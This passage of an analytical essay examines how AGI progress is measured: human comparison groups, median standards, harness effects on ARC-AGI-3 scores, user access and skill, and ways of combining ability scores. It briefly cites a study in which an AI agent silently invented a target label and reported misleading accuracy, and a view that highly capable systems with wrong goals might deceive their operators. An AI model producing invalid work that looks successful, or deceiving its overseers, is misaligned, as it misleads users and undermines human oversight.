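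The people compared with the AI would get the same instructions and tools. Otherwise, an AI with web access could beat them on a test of historical facts without remembering any history. But even if everyone has web access, the test measures searching more than memory, so Burnell and colleagues think researchers need to decide which tools to allow for each test.

Educated members of the public are a sensible comparison group for attention or reasoning, but less so for specialised knowledge and skills. The full list of abilities includes writing code and knowing law and medicine. An AI could outperform most of the sample in these areas and still be worse than any professional. The team says these profiles can't replace tests on the actual work a system will do.

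As of late 2026, DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a complete profile of any real system. The three profiles in the March paper are of hypothetical systems. One obstacle was a lack of good tests, especially for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five abilities in a contest on the data-science site Kaggle.

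One winning entry shows how much work remained. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes simple games that test executive functions. In one, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku noted that its farm could no longer be ready in time and called the plan a "critical mistake". It then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

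The designer, zxsimon, tried the games on five people, who found them easy. That is reasonable evidence that the games are easy for humans, but the sample is too small to give a useful percentile. Each person is 20% of the sample, so the test couldn't distinguish an AI at the 65th percentile from one at the 75th. zxsimon admits that success at the games may not carry over to real work.

Other researchers have used the ten faculties without a human sample. *Gubernaut* (2026) tests a software layer that regulates how an agent reacts to social pressure, and reports less reactivity in 15 of 16 comparisons. It classes this as an improvement in social cognition, but acknowledges that the result isn't a score against a human baseline. An agent can improve and still be worse than most people at social cognition.

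### Above the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people would also fail this test. Half of the sample is below the median on each faculty, so people are above it on an average of only five of the ten.

If the faculties were independent, the chance of being above the median on all ten would be the same as the chance of ten heads in a row:

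(½)¹⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,024

If people's scores on different abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass. But people who do well on one set of cognitive questions also tend to do well on others, as Scientific American notes, although psychologists disagree about why. This makes passing more likely, because someone above the median on memory has a better than even chance of being above the median on reasoning too.

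A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a person's score on each of the ten faculties, measured from the median, is G + S, where G is a general ability that affects all ten scores and S is a separate strength or weakness in that faculty. If G and the ten values of S are independent and have the same distribution, symmetric around zero, the correlation between any two faculties is 0.5. A person is above the median on all ten if G is larger than every value of −S. Each of these eleven values is equally likely to be the largest, so one person in eleven is above the median on all ten.

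The table gives the results for other correlations, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Correlation between any two faculties | People above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | About 4% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.7 | About 17% |

Even with a correlation of 0.7, about five people in six would fail, so "median on everything" is a much stricter standard than "a typical person". A standard that most people meet would have to allow more weaknesses. For example, it could require only that a system score above the bottom tenth on every faculty. About 35% of people would pass if the faculties were independent, and about 60% if the correlation were 0.5.

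Burnell and colleagues also describe a system that scores at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. If scores on the faculties had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, only about one person in 100,000 would reach that level. The researchers wouldn't treat even that result as conclusive, because no practical sample can include the full range of human ability.

### Average adults, specialists, geniuses and organisations

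The objection that people wouldn't qualify under the strict reading of AGI either is also an argument for comparing AI with average adults. A system that could do "anything a human can do on a computer" would have to match the best person at each task, because one human can prove difficult theorems and another can write a hit song. That is a much higher standard than ordinary ability, which the phrase may sound like it describes. Forrester similarly objects that several of Marcus's ten tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI.

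Employers have a good reason to compare AI with professionals rather than average adults. A company that needs a contract checked would hire a lawyer, so it cares little whether AI can beat the average adult at law. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with professionals for much the same reason. People who expect AGI to bring great discoveries or great dangers may also find the average adult too low a standard, since most people don't make scientific breakthroughs.

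The argument from ordinary people is a convincing objection to defining general intelligence by specialist performance. But a system can be as generally intelligent as an ordinary person and still be no use to a law firm. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a standard somewhere in between, the "well-educated adult". Another compromise would be to compare AI with a typical person who has had, say, a month's training in the task, because people also have to learn their jobs.

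Whichever group researchers choose, they also have to find people who represent it. It is unclear which group the test-takers for ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor to ARC-AGI-3, represent. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, they received $5 per task and a show-up fee of $115 to $150, and another description appears to call them "STEM professionals". Even so, only two to five people out of nine found the intended solution to some of the puzzles. An AI that beats this group might be ahead of the public, of scientists and engineers, or only of the kind of people who take paid tests.

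For an employer, even "specialist" is too vague. It is more useful to compare AI with the person the company could hire for the money, who may be a trainee rather than the median professional. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may be comparing AI with no legal help.

Specialists also use AI themselves. Morris and colleagues raise this problem with self-driving cars. They think researchers might do better to compare the cars with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. If AI improves a translator's work, the standard rises each time the translator gets a better model. AI alone could still beat a specialist who uses it, because people don't always use it well, as the Boston Consulting Group experiment showed.

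Demis Hassabis has proposed judging AI by what the best humans can do. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reports his "Einstein test", in which developers would train an AI only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed this test. It fits his definition of AGI, since Einstein's work shows that a human brain can make such a discovery. But no individual has all the abilities that the definition requires, so he is in effect comparing AI with the best of the whole species.

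The best humans do matter for safety. Morris and colleagues expect many of the most extreme risks to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system with the wrong goal might be able to deceive the people who operate it. A few geniuses who were still more capable than the system would do little to reduce that risk if they weren't supervising it.

Top performers also make an unstable baseline. ARC Prize originally scored ARC-AGI-3 against the second-best human. Players start without knowing the rules, so the best results partly reflect lucky guesses. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score against such a tight baseline. ARC Prize also capped the score for each level at 100%, so someone who easily beat the baseline on most levels but missed it on one would score below 100% overall. The foundation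 has since made the baseline less sensitive to exceptional performances, a change that can alter an AI's score even if the AI plays exactly as before.

Some people compare AI with an organisation instead of a person. In 2024, OpenAI's five-tier scale included AI able to do the "work of an organization". Fortune (2024) pointed out that DeepMind's levels had nothing similar. DeepMind's top level requires a system to outperform every human, but no engineer can design, build and certify an airliner alone. An AI could therefore be better than any individual at each task and still be unable to run an aircraft manufacturer, if it couldn't coordinate the work.

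"An organisation" is also an imprecise standard, because organisations differ even more than people do. Huang thought AI could build a short-lived app company but not Nvidia, though both are organisations.

Comparisons with organisations may become more natural as AI agents work in larger teams. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that together can do more than any one model. Comparing a thousand agents with one clerk, or the reverse, would then give a misleading picture of how capable AI is. It would be fairer for an employer to compare the agents with the staff that the same money would hire.

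## Which users can get the capability

An AI might check contracts better than nearly every lawyer and still be no help to most people who have a contract to check. Some can't afford it, or can only get a restricted version. Others use it through software that limits what it can do, describe the job badly, or accept a wrong answer.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose a model can do a job when everything is set up well, and 80% of the people who need the job done can get the model. If half of them have suitable software, and two-thirds of that half explain the job properly and catch any errors, only about 27% of the people who need the job done get a good result (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.67). Giving everyone suitable software would double that figure without any change to the model.

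### One model, two scores

The effect of software is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, because Astra's two scores on it came from the same model. The agent has to try actions to see what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. People can solve all the games.

In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry notes from one move to the next but lost the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out again anything it hadn't written down. It compensated partly by inventing a compact, algebra-like shorthand for rules, positions and planned moves, and scored 62.7%. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, kept Astra's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. Astra's best score there was 99.9%.

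ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Costs in the table are to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
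| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra did far better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. This complicates the usual explanation of the gap, because a model set not to reason should have little reasoning to preserve. Much of the gain probably comes from the rest of the history that the adapter keeps. The adapter also cost less to run at every setting, presumably because Astra redid less work.

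OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about the harness for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% under the official conditions. OpenAI ran its own test with retained reasoning and argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, and it now publishes both kinds of score.

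Many reports of the Astra launch, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The two models are 55 points apart in the standard harness, and the other 37 points of the difference come from changing Astra's harness. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. For comparisons with people, the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions they played under, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

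The choice of harness also affects what paying customers get. Willison noted at the launch that Astra costs developers $10 per million tokens (word fragments) it reads and $50 per million it writes. Developers pay the same rates whether or not their product keeps the model's reasoning between requests, but they get a weaker agent if it discards the reasoning.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after Astra's result it claimed only meaningful progress towards generalisation. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

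### What gets lost between the model and the user

A model can lack information because its harness lost it between moves or because the user never provided it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

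When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse than a control group that mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge.

Some correct answers were lost during the conversations and others afterward. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. When a model did mention a relevant condition, about half of the users still left it out of their final answer. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

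The models in this study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were old by late 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do with the models, so a newer model's benchmark score can't show whether people would do better with it.

Medical training seems to help people use a language model for diagnosis. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students are more likely than people without medical training to know which symptoms to mention and to recognise a plausible answer. However, the two trials used different cases and scoring, so we can't attribute the whole difference between their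 results to training.

### Novices in the laboratory and on screen

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA.

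Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no significant benefit on its main measure.

It is only weak evidence of no benefit, though. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For those models and users, a modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

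The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. About 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image, even though much of the work involved judging things by eye. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone wouldn't have fixed the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

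Novices gained much more when all the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices using models of roughly the same generation. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did even better on these written tests without the novices, though laboratory work still requires a person to carry it out.

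### When AI helps beginners catch up

People who aren't experts can also benefit from AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to an imaginary boss. Without AI, participants with more education outscored those with less by 0.55 standard deviations. When both groups had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap fell to 0.14. Less educated participants with AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations above more educated participants without it.

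Other studies suggest that AI can widen gaps between users. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped those whose businesses were doing well and hurt those whose businesses were doing badly. *Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests that AI narrows gaps when its output is reliably good or when somebody has built expertise into it, as with a customer-service assistant trained on the conversations of the best agents, but can widen them when users have to decide which output to accept. This explanation fits much of the evidence. The Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended advice and had to choose what to act on. The consultants in the 2023 Boston Consulting Group experiment faced a similar problem on the one task that GPT-4 was bad at.

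A small experiment shows why judging the output is hard. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and the same AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions made clear that the data didn't record who had left. Without guidance, the agent would invent a "leaver" label from some of the employee data and then use the same data to predict it. The resulting accuracy was often above 90%, but it didn't measure how well the model could predict who would leave.

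Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work. Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Those with more data-science expertise more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, which left them less time to finish. These patterns are tentative because the study had only 20 participants.

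A beginner can also produce correct work without understanding it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Among students whose AI agent edited the code directly, those who knew little web programming submitted code as accurate as the code from those who knew a lot. But the less knowledgeable students did worse on questions about how their own code worked. AI therefore closed the gap if the capability is getting a working game, but not if it includes explaining the code or noticing when it is wrong.

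Skill with AI may matter separately from knowledge of the subject. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 students spend three days learning how language models work, either with ChatGPT or with ordinary resources. The gains from ChatGPT depended on students' ability to prompt it and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Students who were weak at prompting and checking gained little or did worse. A simple map of the topics to study reduced the differences between students, so good instructions can make up for some missing skill.

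### Price, country and habit

Even an easy-to-use model doesn't help someone who can't afford it. The standard paid plan for ChatGPT cost $20 a month in early 2026. That was about 17 hours' pay at Argentina's minimum wage, using the wage and exchange rate that Cruces and colleagues give for late 2025. Participants in their experiment got the assistant free, so the study shows what AI could do for less educated people who have access, but not how many have it.

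Use of AI is very uneven between countries. In September 2025, Anthropic found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, compared with 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Use relative to population rose strongly with national income. Anthropic (2026) reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% in its previous report. Within the United States, however, the states that used Claude least were catching up.

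Income doesn't fully explain how deeply people in different countries use AI. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compared subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan by how much reasoning the model did for them. The leading countries had three times as much reasoning per user as the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam ranked above many richer countries. OpenAI acknowledges that this is partly a selection effect. Where $20 is a large share of income, the people who pay it are likely to be unusually keen users.

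India's AI use looks low or high depending on the measure. Its use of Claude was low for its population, but *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap* places India among the top five countries for reasoning per ChatGPT subscriber. India's ten leading cities had about half of its AI users but less than 10% of its population, so they had at least roughly nine times as many users per person as the rest of the country.

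Language could be another barrier. OpenAI lists it among the possible causes of the differences between countries, along with internet connections and education, but didn't measure its effect. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks in several languages and have native speakers judge the results.

People with the same subscription also use it very differently. OpenAI reported that a subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. Among companies, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reported that the top tenth by use generated 8.3 times as much output per user as companies in the middle in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. Both groups had access to the same models. OpenAI ranked the companies by the same measure it compared, so some gap was inevitable and only its growth is informative.

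A light user may just have easy questions, so heavy use isn't the same as success. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that OpenAI would also profit from heavier use. Anthropic tried to measure success more directly. People who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users, and about three points more often when the two groups were compared on the same narrow kinds of task. However, Claude judged which conversations were successful. The longer-term users may have improved with experience, or people who got poor results may have given up before reaching six months.

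### Capability that only some customers get

Companies also restrict some abilities on purpose. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A security company with Mythos may therefore get help that Fable's safeguards would block for an ordinary subscriber.

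OpenAI limited Astra to selected organisations at launch and planned to lift that limit within days. But it also kept the model's most dangerous cybersecurity abilities for a small group of vetted users, Business Standard reported, after judging that Astra could find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself.

The share of users who can get a capability depends on company policy and can change overnight while the model stays the same. A test of the public version could miss what the model can do for vetted users, and a test of the version restricted to them would exaggerate what everyone else can get.

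### Is this only a question of distribution?

Someone could object that the number of people who can use a system doesn't affect whether it is AGI. A drug that cures a disease doesn't become less effective because few patients can afford it. Similarly, if OpenAI closed every account but one, fewer people would benefit from Astra, but it would be as capable as before.

The objection seems right about price and restricted release. These obstacles matter a great deal for who benefits from AI, and they help explain why it spreads slowly through the economy, but they shouldn't lower a system's score on a scale of general intelligence. Although the cost of running a task is a property of the system, a particular customer's ability to afford it is not.

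The objection is weaker for harnesses. A model can't play a game until some software shows it the board and passes on its moves, so even using the standard harness is a choice about what system to test. Burnell and colleagues add that companies often don't disclose how their systems work internally, and that separating the model from the other parts may be impossible. When OpenAI released Astra, it also updated the harness for its coding agent, Codex, so a customer who noticed an improvement in Codex couldn't tell which change had caused it.

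On this view, 62.7% and 99.9% are both correct scores, for two different systems. There has to be some limit on what the harness may contribute, because a program that contained the solution to every game would give any model a perfect score. But the adapter's features, which keep earlier reasoning and condense a long history, would help with many kinds of long task besides ARC-AGI-3. That is a good reason to credit Astra with the higher score, as long as anyone who quotes it also names the harness.

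User skill is the hardest case. Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors too, but a good doctor asks about what's missing. If an AI gives the right diagnosis only to people who already know which symptoms matter, it lacks an ability that a competent professional has. Bean and colleagues' study doesn't measure how large this shortfall is, because nobody in it consulted a doctor. A better test would send similar groups of patients to an AI and to a doctor, then compare what each group concluded.

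The faulty employee models in Ma and colleagues' experiment are also partly the AI's failures. The agent made the mistake by default, and expertise mainly helped people notice it. Under a definition that requires autonomy, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, this should count against the system, since a highly autonomous worker wouldn't need an expert to catch its basic errors.

A claim that a system does 60% of a set of tasks can therefore still hold despite the objection if it specifies the harness and how much help the user gave. A claim that 60% of users get the right result is different, because it describes how well people and AI work together. Those users' failures can count against the system's ability only to the extent that a human professional would have served the same users better.

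## Combining the measurements into one score

Brockman's "70 to 80% there" was a single number for something that people can measure in many ways. Calculating such a number requires choosing what to measure, how much each measurement should count, and how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. These choices can change the result as much as the AI's abilities do.

### Universal intelligence

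In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to settle them with mathematics. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a program, a person or anything else that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to the agent with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and gets a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one, but a good player will notice if they are biased and change the guess.

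Their formula adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent π, and the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

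The score also depends on how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first is far ahead after 100 rounds (90 to 36), but the second is ahead after 1,000. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how much early and late rewards are worth.

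An agent that acts at random gets a low score. One that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, and one that also remembers earlier moves or plans a step ahead scores higher still. Even the table-keeping agent scores higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue can't do anything except play chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, gets the highest score.

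The formula doesn't specify where general intelligence begins between the random agent and AIXI, or where the human level is. Legg and Hutter didn't know where a person would come on the scale, and thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Anyone who wanted to use the scale to define AGI would have to add a cut-off.

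Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Confirming K would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce an answer. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value as computation increases. A practical test can only try an agent in a sample of environments.

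The weights are also open to dispute because K depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. But a difference of only 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000, so switching from one reasonable language to another could change how the same agents rank.

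Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weighting has odd practical consequences. Describing a hospital would take an enormously long program, so an agent's performance there would barely affect its score, even though that performance might be all a hospital manager wants to know about.

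### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test results tend to rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with 16 broad abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

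Each of the remaining ten abilities is worth 10 points, for a total of 100%. The October 2025 paper scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
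| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, but none came from speed, storing memories or retrieving knowledge. Both models scored zero on the memory tests, which include remembering, a day later, a new person's name and the ending of a draft novel. They also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

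The 100% score that Todd describes as the human level is high for a human. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that their "well-educated adult" is someone who has mastered everything in the tests, and a college degree alone wouldn't be enough. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or musical rhythm.

Like other benchmarks, the scale gives no credit for ability beyond full marks, which GPT-5 already had in mathematics. That makes sense for measuring how close a system is to human breadth, but it means the total doesn't show how powerful the system is.

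The top-level weights are equal, but some of the weights below them are strange. Planning, such as arranging a trip under several constraints, is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. A natural-sounding voice that can keep up a conversation is worth 3. Working out unstated rules from feedback is also worth only 1 point, although a very similar ability is central to ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

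Other reasonable weights would change the total considerably. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, and 50% if the three kinds of memory did instead. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to emphasise breadth.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scale for fixing the ten abilities in advance, because a company can't pass by choosing the tests its model does best on. It also distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests for machines and weight them. Evidence that the theory describes people well therefore doesn't show that 10 points is the right weight for hearing.

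There appear to be no official scores for models released in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November 2026 paper on human and AI coevolution still uses the original table. This may be partly because the scale has no automatic test that anyone can run on a new model. Graders assess its list of tasks by hand, and different graders can reach different totals.

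GPT-5's 57% is therefore out of date, but nobody can say exactly by how much. For example, GPT-5 got no points for working out unstated rules from feedback, while Astra did very well at a similar challenge in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Credit for that skill would add at most one point. Memory is a bigger uncertainty, because a grader would have to decide whether saving notes and searching them later counts as storing a memory.

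Adam Khoja, one of the scale's creators, put the chance of a score of at least 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030 in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay he wrote with Laura Hiscott. According to a note on the essay, he later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Khoja and Hiscott expect most of the remaining progress to come from ordinary research and engineering. A system that scores 95% must have at least half marks in every ability, because it has lost only 5 points, whereas a system that scores 90% could still have a zero in one.

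### How far strengths offset weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be unable to store any long-term memories, a form of "amnesia" that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to fix the total itself. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, lets a gain of 10 points in one ability cancel a loss of 10 in another. Fourati replaces it with a family of generalised means. For abilities with scores x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

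Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores matter more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

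Suppose a system scores 70 on eight abilities and 5 on the other two. Its developers have time to raise either the eight strong abilities or the two weak ones by 10 points each.

| Way of combining the scores | Score now | If the eight strong abilities rise to 80 | If the two weak abilities rise to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57 | 65 | 59 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 41 | 46 | 51 |
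| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 19 | 20 | 40 |
| Minimum | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The same system scores anywhere from 5 to 57, depending on which of the four means is used. The developers should next improve its strong abilities if the score is an arithmetic mean, and its weak ones if it is any of the other three.

The right mean depends on how work uses the abilities. If the scores are chances of success and each task needs only one ability, the system will succeed at 57% of an even mix of tasks, which is exactly the arithmetic mean. If each task needs all ten abilities and failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.7⁸ × 0.05², or about 1 in 7,000, which is the geometric mean (as a fraction) raised to the tenth power. Most work is probably somewhere in between. For example, a translator needs reading but not musical rhythm.

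A model's strengths can also make up for its weaknesses in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate for missing long-term memory by giving a model a huge amount of text at once, and for unreliable recall by giving it a search tool. They call these workarounds "contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, because the workarounds are expensive and don't cope well with work that builds up over weeks. But people use notebooks and search engines too. If an AI with good notes could run a long project as well as a person, it would be hard to justify scoring its memory as zero. A better objection is that these workarounds often fail, which tests on long projects can show.

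Fourati doesn't choose a single p. Instead, his combined score averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, the system in the example scores about 40. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati uses 58% for GPT-5, a point more than Hendrycks and colleagues' published total.)

These low scores depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. If any score in a profile is zero, the geometric mean is zero and the harmonic mean requires dividing by zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the combined score to about 36%. No existing test can distinguish a millionth of human memory from a hundredth, so about 12 points of difference in the combined score reflect his choice of replacement value, not the model's abilities.

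Fourati argues that 24% fits GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 better than 58% does, since two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles, so there is no reason they should match a share of human ability.

He also applied the method to 17 benchmarks and four models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro came first, but the order of the models below it depends on which mean is used. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58 against 57) but a much lower harmonic mean (11 against 17). Two tests explain most of the difference in harmonic means. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% at understanding what is on a computer screen, a serious weakness for an office agent, while Claude scored 36.2%. On a set of very hard contest problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. The harmonic mean gives this 0.6-point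 difference more weight than the 33-point difference on screens. A measure meant to reveal serious weaknesses can therefore magnify noise on tests that almost every model fails.

A system with full marks in everything scores 100% whichever of these means we use, and any weakness brings the score below 100%. Fourati and Hendrycks therefore agree about what would count as AGI on this scale and disagree only about how far GPT-5 was from it.

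### Does one factor explain the scores?

A single score would lose little information if models that were good at one thing were always good at everything else. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, to explain why people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. This factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI. He collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the scores were missing. He had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He calculated the weighted combination of these five scores that captured the most variation between models. This one factor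 explained 90% of the variation, much more than g explains in people.

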